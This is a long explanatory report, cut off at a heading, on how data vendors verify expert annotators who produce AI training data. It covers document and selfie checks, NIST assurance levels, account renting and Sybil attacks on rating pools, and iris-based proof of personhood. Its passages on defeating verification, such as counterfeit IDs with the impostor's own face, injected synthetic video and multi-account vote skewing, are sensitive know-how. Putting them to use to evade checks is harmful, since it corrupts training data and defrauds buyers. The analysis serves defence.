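# Identity and credential verification for the expert annotators who produce AI training data

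## What expert annotators do and what a buyer needs to know about them

Expert annotators are people with specialist knowledge whom companies pay to write, rate or correct the material that trains and tests AI models. Doctors, lawyers, physicists, accountants and software engineers do this work, mostly from home and mostly as contractors. AI developers buy much of it through data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Scale AI (which runs the Outlier platform). These vendors recruit the annotators, assign the tasks and sell the results, so a developer can pay a doctor's rate for work by someone it has never met. Identity and credential verification is how vendors and developers check that the annotator is a real person, holds the claimed qualification and did the work.

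### How expert work enters a model

A language model learns first from a very large body of text, and then from smaller amounts of material that people prepare for training. Some of this material is written answers. An annotator writes the reply a good assistant would give to a question a user might ask, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Some of it is ratings. An annotator compares or scores several of the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then uses the predictions to steer the first model towards answers that people prefer. *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, beSpacific's extract from a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, traces ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people whom firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired for these two jobs.

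Training on ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable, according to the same report. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code to test whether it works. Almost no other profession has a test like that, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. The Advisor Perspectives column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this job to designing the bar exam.

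Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum of the scores on its criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, working at Scale AI, divide that sum by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. A second AI model, the judge, determines which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

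A hypothetical rubric for whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, may take ibuprofen gives an answer 1.0 point for warning of bleeding (essential), 0.7 for sending the patient to a pharmacist or doctor (important) and 0.3 for using plain language (optional). An answer that warns in plain language but doesn't refer the patient to anyone gets 1.3 out of 2.0 points, a score of 0.65. If the rubric's author didn't know about the interaction and made "says the two are safe together" the essential criterion, the best correct answer would score 0.5 and a dangerous one could score 1.0. Such a mistake distorts the score of every answer the model tries for that question, which was sixteen at a time in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, while a mistaken written answer is one bad example among many.

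That mechanism gives a buyer a reason to care who wrote a rubric, but it does not prove that credentialed authors write better ones. In the main experiments at Scale AI, other language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

One project may call for several kinds of work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the Verge report, describes the experience of a contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, on a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review.

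### The supply chain and its figures

Developers disclose little about their annotators. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model), where Anthropic lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, which ConductAtlas excerpts, Anthropic adds that workers on data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Neither passage names a vendor.

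Vendors split the work into self-contained units, according to the news site Bianet, and in each one a contractor evaluates, corrects or generates a piece of data. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who belongs to a Mercor team of 40 that writes prompts about fictional pupils and families. A second team reviews the AI's answers, and a third fills in further information. The contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and the managers of one contractor, Katya, referred to the developer only as "the client".

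How many experts there are depends on what the speaker is counting. Mercor alone has produced these figures:

- It hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished.
- It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times.
- It has over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network, as its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company; Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* relayed the figure in September 2026.
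- It has "more than five million experts in our network getting paid", in the words of Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the November post that announced a funding round at a $20 billion valuation.

These figures cannot all describe the same group. Four million dollars a day split among 30,000 people is about $133 each, which is plausible for part-time work. Split among five million people, it would be 80 cents each. The largest figure most likely includes everyone who has registered, so a buyer can't take it as the number of people whose expertise has been confirmed. The same caution applies to other vendors' figures. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", according to beSpacific, and Surge AI counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands, according to Dagens PS, citing Fast Company.

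Bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue at roughly $2 billion a year by June 2026. Two people familiar with Handshake's finances told The Information that the company's AI training business was running at nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*).

On pay, Mercor states an average of $111 an hour, and Foody has said about $125. Mercor's own compilation from job sites gives $31 for AI trainers in general; both averages come by way of Dagens PS. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. Rates like these are the top of a very wide range. The job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* computed each platform's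 median advertised rate in early December 2026:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

These are offers, and workers may receive less. Part of the spread comes from platforms hiring in different countries, but among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined, the highest median was still 12.5 times the lowest.

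### Why the work attracts impostors

An annotator can earn much more by falsely claiming to be a physician. Citing an investigation by Rest of World, Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour to physicians in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Cook calls this the same work, which seems too strong, since one rate pays for medical training and the other for a language. But a person in Manila who could pass as an American doctor would see their maximum advertised rate rise by a factor of 24.

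Remote work makes a false claim easier to sustain. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, of which 96% were remote and only 18% were open worldwide, so many able people see well-paid work for which they are ineligible where they live. A false surgeon works alongside hospital colleagues who may notice, but a contractor who submits separate tasks through a web page, under a confidentiality agreement, to an unnamed client has few such colleagues. Each task also shows a reviewer only a small part of what the contractor knows.

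Vendors also have reasons to hurry. Foody told Fast Company that demand from AI labs was three to four times what Mercor could supply. Katya's second job offer from the company arrived on a Sunday, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. According to Mint, Mercor also pays people $250 for getting others to sign on. The payment rewards honest referrals, but it also gives dishonest people a reason to bring in accounts. This evidence doesn't show how common impostors are, but it gives buyers reason not to assume that they are rare.

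### Five claims that a buyer may want confirmed

"We use verified experts" can mean any of several things, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. The worker is human.
2. The worker is distinct from every other worker.
3. The worker is a named legal person.
4. The worker holds the stated qualification.
5. The worker personally did the work.

Confirming any one of these leaves the next one open, as some invented cases show. A man with twelve phones and twelve accounts can pass every check that he is human, but the vendor counts him as twelve workers. (Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.) A woman who opened her only account under a made-up name is distinct from all other workers, but the vendor has no legal identity for her that it could pay, sue or look up. A paralegal may prove who he is with a genuine passport and then claim to be an attorney. A cardiologist with a current licence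 can pass every check in her own name and let a cousin do the tasks, perhaps for a share of the pay, which is known as account renting.

Another difficulty with personal work is that someone can sit at the keyboard and contribute very little. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to critique the AI. The right people were presumably logged in, but the buyer did not get their judgement.

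A vendor also cannot check only the most demanding item on the list and assume that the others hold. A real person may have one document in a maiden name and another in a married name, and open an account with each. Both names are genuine, but the two accounts belong to the same worker.

Not every buyer needs all five. A buyer who wants ordinary users' opinions on a chatbot's tone mainly needs to know that the annotators are different people, since three ratings that agree are weak evidence if one person gave all three. For the warfarin rubric, the buyer needs to know that a qualified person wrote it. The writer's name matters there mostly because a medical register lists people by name, so the vendor needs it to look up the qualification. A buyer who wants to enforce a confidentiality agreement needs the legal name itself.

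### Binding, errors and assurance

Suppose a medical board confirms that Dr Ana Ruiz holds a licence. The vendor still doesn't know whether the applicant who typed her name is Dr Ruiz. Binding is the link between a proven fact (a face, a degree, a licence) and the person now using the account. A vendor has to establish this link at enrolment, by matching the applicant to the record, and maintain it afterwards, because someone else may log in next month.

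Any check can let through someone it should stop (a false acceptance) or stop someone it should let through (a false rejection). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, a vendor that demands a closer match between a face and a passport photograph will turn away more impostors, but also more of the passports' owners.

Assurance is how confident a buyer is entitled to be in a claim after a worker has passed a check. It depends on both error rates and also on who applies. If p is the share of impostors among applicants, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then the share of genuine people among those who pass is

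(1 − p)(1 − r) / [(1 − p)(1 − r) + p·a]

As an illustration, suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine experts. If 1,000 people apply and 100 are impostors, 810 genuine experts and 5 impostors pass, so about one admitted worker in 163 is an impostor. The other 90 genuine experts lose the work. If a well-paid project draws 500 impostors among the 1,000 applicants, 450 genuine experts and 25 impostors pass, or one impostor in 19 admitted workers. The buyer should then have much less confidence that an admitted worker is genuine, even though the check's error rates haven't changed. To do this calculation for a real vendor, a buyer would need the vendor's error rates and an estimate of how many applicants are impostors.

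Mercor publicly claims an acceptance rate of 1% to 2%, according to Bianet, but that rate cannot replace those figures. It measures how many applicants the company rejects, and a skilled impostor may do better in a competitive selection than a real doctor who is tired.

Confidence in one claim also does not establish another. Suppose a buyer is 99% sure that Dr Ruiz's licence is genuine but only 80% sure that she was the person at the keyboard. The buyer can then be at most 80% sure that she both wrote the rubric and holds a genuine licence, and a more thorough search of the medical register will not raise that limit.

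## Checking legal identity with documents and face matching

A vendor that needs an annotator's legal name usually asks for a picture of a government document and a live picture of the annotator's face. Vendors often call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking. Mercor, Handshake AI, Mindrift and Alignerr all use the verification company Persona, although each can configure the check differently.

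### Mercor's check, step by step

In the latest version of its guide to identity verification, Mercor describes this sequence:

1. The applicant starts on Mercor's site and moves to Persona, on a phone. Persona works out the applicant's country from the internet address and expects a home address there, so Mercor tells applicants to switch off any VPN.
2. The applicant photographs the front of a passport, national identity card or driver's licence, and the back if Persona asks for it.
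3. The applicant records a short video of their face, turning left and right when prompted.
4. Persona decides most cases within moments. Some need further review, which can take up to one business day.

An applicant who fails can try several times before having to write to Mercor's support staff. Applicants must pass before joining a project, and Mercor withholds referral payments until they do.

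The document photograph is used to check that the document is genuine. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards, distinguishes counterfeits, which someone other than the issuing authority made, from tampered documents, which are genuine ones that someone has altered. Software can catch some of both by looking for contradictions. For example, a passport repeats its holder's details in a machine-readable strip, so changing only the printed name creates a mismatch.

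Workers also have to show the camera the original document, because a screen could show an edited copy. Mercor refuses photographs of a screen, and *Persona identity verification FAQs*, a help page for Alignerr's workers, also has a rule against a picture of a picture.

A document check alone does not stop someone from using a genuine document that was stolen, so the payments company Stripe recommends adding a face comparison in *Adding selfie checks*. The software compares the geometry of the face in the selfie with the portrait on the document.

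The head turns are part of a liveness check, which tests whether the person is there at that moment. A printed photograph of the passport's owner might match the portrait closely, but it doesn't show the face from the side. Persona's *Selfie Verification* explains that, by default, Persona collects images of the face looking to the centre, left and right.

Two vendors that both use Persona may run different tests. According to Persona's *Verification Checks*, only some of the checks it runs determine whether an applicant passes, and Persona will change the defaults for a customer. According to its *Selfie Verification configurations*, a customer can ask for one forward-facing image instead of three poses, which is easier for the applicant but weaker against fraud. The customer can also have the selfie compared with the applicant's most recent document, even if that document failed its own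 check.

Some checks may not run. Persona's *Understanding Government ID Verification* gives the example of an American driver's licence that failed verification. Of ten required checks, six passed, one failed and three came back "not applicable", which Persona reports when it hasn't collected the information a check needs. The head turns Mercor asks for fit the three-pose setting, but its guide doesn't list the checks an applicant must pass, so a buyer would have to ask for that list.

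### From one check to a check at each offer

An earlier version of Mercor's *Complete ID Verification* told contractors that they would in most cases complete the identity check "only once", though Mercor might ask again if circumstances required. An earlier version of Mercor's *Project Onboarding* also described a single check. The latest versions of both guides tell contractors that in most cases they will repeat the check each time they accept a new offer.

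Checking identity only once is the older policy, but neither guide dates the change, and the practice may have changed somewhat before or after the wording did. Not every vendor has switched to repeated checks. Handshake AI's *Identity Verification* describes a one-time requirement before the first project. Repeating the check matters because someone else may have taken over the account since its owner passed the first one.

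### Where the flow stands among the NIST levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) for identity proofing in the proofing volume of its digital identity standard, SP 800-63-4 (*Digital Identity Guidelines*, 2025). NIST writes these guidelines for federal agencies, so a data vendor doesn't have to follow them, but they give buyers a common scale.

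The levels depend partly on the quality of the evidence, which NIST rates as fair, strong or superior. A student or employee card can be fair evidence, and a physical driver's licence is normally strong. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, carries data that the issuer has signed cryptographically, so a verifier can confirm that the data came from the issuer and that nobody has altered it.

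NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets these conditions, among others:

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One item, fair or better | One superior item, two strong items, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Setting | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site, with a trained agent in the room or on video at a supervised kiosk |
| Biometrics | Optional | Optional, since other ways of linking person to document exist | The provider must collect and keep a sample |

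Mercor asks for one document. A passport meets the IAL2 evidence requirement by itself only if the provider checks the digital signature on its chip. Otherwise, NIST counts it as strong evidence at most. Mercor's guide describes photographing the document, not reading a chip, so the process collects enough evidence for IAL1 but not for IAL2, even though it includes a face match that IAL1 doesn't require.

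It isn't clear that the flow fully meets IAL1 either. At every level, the provider must check the applicant's core details and government identifier, such as a document number, against an authoritative or credible source, though at the higher levels it can check the issuer's digital signature instead. It must also confirm that the applicant isn't recorded as dead, and send notice of the proofing to an address it has validated. Mercor mentions none of these steps to contractors. Persona could be doing some of them without the applicant seeing. In Persona's guide *What is government ID verification?*, DeNicola (2023) notes that a company can sometimes compare a document's details with the issuing agency's database, but cautions companies against relying on document verification alone.

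Mercor also sends a code to the applicant's phone, but that doesn't raise the level much because applicants type in the number themselves. NIST accepts a returned code as proof of ownership when the provider has validated the number or address and tied it to the evidence.

No check that an annotator completes alone at home can reach IAL3. A remote check can reach IAL2 if the vendor asks for a second document or has the annotator's phone read the passport chip.

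### How often the checks may err

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* sets maximum error rates for providers that follow the standard:

| Check | Error | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated document check | Accepts a false document | 10% |
| Automated document check | Rejects a genuine document | 10% |
| Face match | Matches two different people | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Face match | Fails to match a person with their own portrait | 1% |
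| Liveness check | Accepts an attempt to impersonate someone | Under 7% |

For any one demographic group, a biometric error rate may be at most a quarter worse than the rate for everybody.

These are limits, not measurements, so a good product may do far better and an untested one may do worse. Neither Mercor's guide nor Persona's guides to the document and selfie checks give measured rates. But NIST requires providers to have independent bodies periodically test their face-matching and attack-detection software, and to publish at least a summary of the results. A buyer can reasonably ask a vendor for those results and for the separate results on documents.

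The limit for accepting false documents is a thousand times looser than the limit for matching the wrong face. The face rate measures how often one person's face happens to pass for another's, while the document rate measures how often forgeries are accepted. An impostor who steals his brother's passport, or picks a victim who looks like him, should have a much better chance than 1 in 10,000 of passing the face match. NIST addresses this risk for human reviewers by requiring their training to cover attacks by relatives, twins and people of similar appearance.

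An impostor only has to beat the checks that could detect his method. Multiplying the three false acceptance limits together, which gives about one chance in 1.4 million, can therefore understate the buyer's risk. If an impostor orders a counterfeit licence with a false name and his own photograph, he will pass the face match and the liveness check, because the face is his and he is present. Only the document check could stop him, and a provider that just meets the NIST limit would let one such card in ten through.

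Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants bring a card like that to a provider operating exactly at the limits. On the first attempt, 10 of them pass, along with about 802 of the 900 genuine applicants, if the document and face errors are independent and no genuine applicant fails the liveness check. About one admitted worker in 81 is then an impostor, and the other 98 genuine applicants have to try again.

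Retries help those genuine people, but also forgers. If each attempt were independent, three attempts would raise a forger's chance of passing from 10% to 27%. The real increase is probably smaller for someone who keeps showing the same card, since the software is likely to reject it again for the same reason. It could be larger for someone who improves the forgery after each rejection.

Further review may catch some of these cases, depending on whether a person does it. Persona's customers can send unclear cases to an automatic process or to a person, and Mercor's guide doesn't specify which Mercor uses. NIST requires human reviewers to be trained in security features and signs of tampering, to have tools such as magnifiers, and to be reassessed every year.

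### Forged images and synthetic faces

A remote check relies on images of a document, which limits what it can establish about the physical object. NIST's *IAL2 Remote Identity Proofing*, guidance for the previous edition of the standard, calls remote validation "particularly challenging". Holographic coatings and colour-shifting inks change as the document moves, so a live video can show features that a single photograph can't. Raised lettering is meant to be checked by touch, which isn't possible remotely.

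Generative AI lets an attacker make a video of a face that resembles the victim, or an image of a document that never existed. The attacker can then feed it into the connection between the phone's camera and the server that makes the comparison, bypassing the camera. NIST calls this an injection attack and considers every type of remote proofing vulnerable to it in some way, including live video calls with a trained agent.

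Face matching offers no protection here, because a good synthetic video of the victim will match the victim's portrait. Liveness checks help somewhat, since the forged video must pass them as well as reach the server, but NIST does not consider them sufficient in every case. It therefore requires providers to look for virtual cameras, emulated devices and phones with their built-in restrictions removed, and to check every submitted image for signs of manipulation. For live sessions it also requires unpredictable prompts, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and the face. Mercor's prompts are easier to prepare for, because it discloses in a public guide that applicants will be asked to turn left and right.

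Mercor's move towards Persona's phone app may help prevent injection attacks. Under the earlier guide, contractors could complete the check on a phone or a computer, but Mercor now wants them to finish it on a phone, usually in the app. An app can generally collect more information about the device and its camera than a web page can. Mercor gives no reason for the change.

NIST judges that such attacks are possible but gives no success rate. None of this evidence shows how often they succeed against annotator platforms.

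### A stolen identity and a lent one

If a thief applies with a physician's stolen passport, the document check should pass because the passport is genuine, but the face match should stop him. If he has only a copy of her details, he can put them on a counterfeit card with his own photograph, and the face match will pass. Looking up the name and number in an official database then makes things worse, because it confirms that the details are real. The lookup would expose him only if it also returned the official portrait. If the vendor then searches the medical register for her name, it will find a valid licence.

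Some less technical controls work better against this thief. The real physician would learn that someone had used her identity from the notice that NIST requires, if it was sent to an address from official records rather than one the thief supplied. A death-records check would stop him if he had chosen a dead physician. Mercor also tells contractors to use the same legal name on the offer, the payment account and the bank account, so the thief would need a bank account in the physician's name, or someone willing to provide one.

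A lent identity is harder to catch, because nobody forges anything. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a test of this on Outlier. A reporter posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain, in a WhatsApp group that traded accounts. "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, asked him to help open an account that Felix would use or sell. Felix registered through a residential proxy, which made his traffic appear to come from a Spanish home, and gave Bartolome's phone number, which received the confirmation message. Outlier then asked for a photo ID, and the reporters stopped.

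They never found out whether the account would have passed. But if Bartolome had been willing, he could have completed the checks himself and let Felix have the account. His document would have been genuine, his face would have matched it and he would have been present, so even a document-and-selfie check that made no errors would have accepted him.

The investigation gives less evidence of how common this is. Felix claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, but he had a reason to sound successful, and another seller took $100 from the reporters without delivering an account. When AlgorithmWatch asked whether the people who sign up are the people who do the tasks, Outlier didn't answer directly. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that the company also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. Identity verification does little to stop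 someone who lends out an account, because that person passes it honestly. The behavioural signals might be more useful, because they concern the person doing the work.

Mercor's repeated checks would make lending an identity more troublesome, because the owner must be available with the document at each new offer. But an owner who receives a share of the pay has a reason to cooperate. A trained agent on a live call might notice someone coaching or threatening the owner, but most applicants to Mercor never speak to an agent during this check.

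### Whether the law requires the check

AlgorithmWatch also reports that companies like Outlier are obliged to carry out KYC checks on workers, as banks do on risky customers, but it cites no law for this. The vendors' explanations are vaguer. Handshake AI's *Troubleshooting Persona identity verification* mentions "compliance requirements for paid work" alongside preventing impersonation, and Mindrift's *Let's get real* notes that users earn and withdraw money. AlgorithmWatch's claim conflates several kinds of law that, broadly, impose different requirements.

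In the United States and the EU, banks and certain other financial firms must identify customers who open accounts. Mercor pays annotators for a service and doesn't open bank accounts for them, so the duty falls more naturally on the companies that move the money. The earlier version of Mercor's identity guide used the label KYC ("know your customer") for Stripe's separate payment check, not for Persona's check. A vendor that held workers' balances itself might have this duty too.

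For tax reporting, Mercor's contractors complete a US tax form, either a W-9 for US persons or a W-8BEN for others. The worker enters a name and tax details and signs. Neither form requires a photograph of a passport or of the worker's face.

American companies may not deal with people on the government's sanctions lists, and they can do little or no business with some countries. A company can face penalties even if it didn't know whom it was paying. Companies therefore have a strong reason to establish annotators' names and locations, but the rules don't require a selfie or any other particular method.

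**DAC7**, an EU directive that has applied since 2023, requires digital platforms to collect and verify the names, addresses and tax numbers of people who sell through them, and to report their earnings to tax authorities. It doesn't require face matching. The directive covers personal services, including tasks done online. It's less clear whether it covers a vendor that buys the work and resells it to a developer, because the directive defines a platform as something that connects sellers with other users.

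American employers must examine identity and work-authorisation documents for each new employee, but this rule doesn't apply to people on Mercor's work platform because Mercor engages them all as independent contractors.

The claim that vendors must do KYC "just as banks" do is therefore too strong. Vendors have legal reasons to know whom they pay, and some may have duties under DAC7 or national laws not covered here. But none of the rules above requires a vendor to compare a selfie with a passport or sets an error rate for doing so. A developer that wants its annotators proofed to IAL2 will have to require that in its contract with the vendor.

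## Proving that each account is one human: proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account. A document check ties an account to a name, but it doesn't show how many people hold a vendor's accounts. Even a perfect check would pass a woman who opens one account in her maiden name and another in her married name. Some schemes provide proof of personhood without revealing who the person is.

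### One person, many votes

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. The term comes from research on networks of computers that share work without a central owner. Such networks often give the same job to several machines so that the others can outvote a faulty one. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) pointed out that this protection fails if one machine can present several identities, because the network may then pick the same machine several times and treat its answers as independent.

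Developers rely on the same protection when they collect several votes on each pair of answers. Suppose a developer draws five accounts at random from a pool of 100 and keeps whichever answer gets the most votes. If honest annotators are evenly split between a blunt answer and a polite one, the blunt answer should win half the time. A man with one account who always votes for the blunt answer raises that to 51%. With 20 accounts he raises it to 68%, so the developer trains its model partly on his preference. In about 5% of comparisons, he casts at least three of the five votes himself.

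A worker with several accounts can damage the data even if he only wants the pay. He may enter the same hasty vote from every account, and the matching votes will look like evidence that the question has a clear answer. On projects where workers review each other's tasks, he may also be able to approve his own work.

A vendor's skills test can't show that each account belongs to a different person, because a capable worker can take it again later under another name. Douceur described the same weakness in tests for computers, such as a puzzle that takes a machine some time to solve. An attacker with the computing power of 20 ordinary machines can pass as 20 machines. If the tests take place at different times, he can pass as any number by reusing the same equipment. Douceur concluded that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic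 conditions.

### Four ways to limit people to one enrolment

World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, relies on biometrics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. By April 2026 it had scanned the irises of 18 million people, according to a company executive whom Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* cites. Enrolment works like this:

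1. The applicant looks into an Orb, a metal ball with sensors that photographs the face and irises. The company built its own device because smartphone cameras capture too little detail of the iris.
2. The Orb converts the iris pattern into an iris code, a string of 12,800 digits according to INSS's *The Orb’s Eye*.
3. A server compares the code with those of everyone who enrolled earlier, as WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, part of an unofficial copy of World's white paper, explains.
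4. If no earlier code is too similar, World accepts the applicant as new and the applicant's phone receives a credential.

According to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World claims that the Orb encrypts its data, sends it to the applicant's phone and then deletes its own copy. But a service that looks for duplicates has to keep something to compare. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects that the iris code still exists somewhere and that a thief could take it. World's engineers have tried to reduce this risk. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for comparing codes while they stay encrypted among several parties. A thief would then need to break into more than one of these parties, although the record would still exist.

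An issuer can instead rely on government documents, since a state limits how many it gives each person. It might issue one credential per tax number, or read the signed chip in a passport. This requires no new hardware, but people with several documents are hard to count. WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* argues that matching different documents to the same person is very error-prone, because addresses change and renewed documents carry new numbers. World has an interest in this argument because it offers the alternative, but the woman with two surnames shows that the problem is real. Accepting only one type of document from one country would avoid much of the problem but exclude everyone without that document.

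In-person gatherings don't need documents or biometrics. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone who wants a credential goes to one of several meeting places at the same time. Organisers close the doors and give each person one token on the way out. Nobody can attend two parties at once, so nobody should get two tokens. Douceur's puzzles have to be simultaneous for the same reason. Tokens should expire so that people can't accumulate them over successive parties, which means participants have to keep attending. This would be a considerable burden for annotators scattered across time zones, and a dishonest organiser could still hand out extra tokens.

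In a web of trust, existing members vouch for new ones. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, consider this a good way to confirm that someone exists but a weak way to confirm that they haven't joined before, since one person can belong to several social circles. Douceur's results imply that if newcomers need three members to vouch for them, three colluding members can admit any number of invented people. They also imply that one person acting alone could obtain 100 identities from 300 honest members who don't coordinate their checks, by introducing himself under a different name to each group of three. A vendor that pays for referrals, as Mercor does, would give members a financial reason to vouch for people who don't exist.

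### How often a new person looks like someone already enrolled

A biometric scheme has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. Suppose there are N such people, and each comparison between two different people gives a false match with probability f. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. So the probability that the scheme wrongly refuses an honest newcomer is:

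1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, the scheme would refuse about 10% of honest newcomers once 100,000 people have enrolled, and 63% once a million have. It would turn away roughly 4,700 of the first 100,000 honest applicants.

The table applies the formula to several rates. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman describes the first as a good benchmark for face recognition across varied images. The second is the limit NIST's identity standard sets for matching a face to a document. Daugman also reports the iris rates, which NIST measured in 1.2 trillion comparisons between two populations with no members in common.

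| False-match rate per comparison | 30,000 enrolled | 100,000 enrolled | 1 million enrolled | 18 million enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face benchmark: 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| NIST's limit for faces: 1 in 10,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Illustration: 1 in 1 million | 3% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Iris, 33% of bits may differ: 1 in 3.4 million | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% | 99.5% |
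| Iris, 30% of bits may differ: 1 in 2 billion | 0.0015% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

Face matching that works well for comparing a selfie with a passport is therefore unsuitable as an automatic test of uniqueness. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a vendor with 30,000 annotators would find about three false matches for each honest applicant. It could still use matches as leads, and look for a shared bank account or device before refusing anyone. Identical twins would remain a problem. According to Daugman, about 1% of people have an identical twin, and in NIST's tests face recognition software couldn't tell identical twins apart.

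Irises do much better because their patterns vary more. Daugman, who devised the original iris code, represents each pattern as 2,048 bits and counts how many differ between two codes. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits, much as two series of coin tosses would. Many of the bits are correlated, but the code still contains about as much randomness as 245 independent tosses, so codes from different eyes are extremely unlikely to differ in less than 30% of their bits. Lowering the permitted difference by one percentage point makes false matches almost ten times rarer, so an operator can tighten the threshold as enrolment grows.

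A stricter threshold lets through more people who are enrolling a second time, since two photographs of the same eye also differ, but the number appears to be modest. In a 2018 NIST evaluation, the most accurate software searched records of 160,000 people and missed about 1 in 150 of those who were enrolled, while falsely matching 1 in 1,000 of those who weren't. At that rate, about 7 of every 1,000 people who tried to enrol twice would succeed on the first attempt. In an earlier NIST evaluation, with 1.6 million people enrolled, some products missed fewer than 1.5%, and about half as many when they used both eyes. Someone deliberately trying to look like a new person might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

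World uses a different iris code, so these results also don't establish its error rates. The risk of a false match varies between ethnic groups. Iris patterns in samples from different groups contain between about 225 and 265 bits of randomness, and a West African sample was near the bottom at 228. Daugman's capacity figures imply that, at the same threshold, the false-match rate is nearly 60 times higher at the low end of that range than at the high end. A vendor that used one threshold for everybody could therefore wrongly refuse people in some groups much more often than in others.

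### Showing "enrolled, and not yet used here" without a name

After enrolment, the holder has to prove to a service that the credential is valid. Showing the credential itself would let services compare records and track the holder across them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A classic example involves a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend Maya wants to convince him that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Maya would have to guess, and she would guess correctly twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers he has good reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

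Personhood schemes use mathematics to achieve something similar in a single message. In one common design:

1. At enrolment, Maya's phone chooses a long secret number. It gives the issuer a scrambled version, from which nobody can feasibly recover the number. The issuer checks that Maya is new and adds the scrambled version to a list.
2. When Maya joins a vendor, her phone combines the secret number with the vendor's name to produce a tag. The same person and vendor always give the same tag, while another vendor's name gives an unrelated one.
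3. The phone sends the tag and a proof that it knows the secret behind some entry on the list and used that secret to make the tag. The proof doesn't reveal which entry.
4. The vendor checks the proof and searches for the tag among those it has already accepted. If it finds the tag, Maya already has an account there.

World calls such tags nullifiers. *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) reports that an upgrade in April 2026 introduced single-use nullifiers and account recovery.

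The vendor learns that someone on the list has joined, and that this person hasn't joined before. But the proof is only as reliable as the list. If a careless issuer enrols Maya twice, she has two secret numbers and can produce two valid proofs with unrelated tags.

### The argument for personhood credentials

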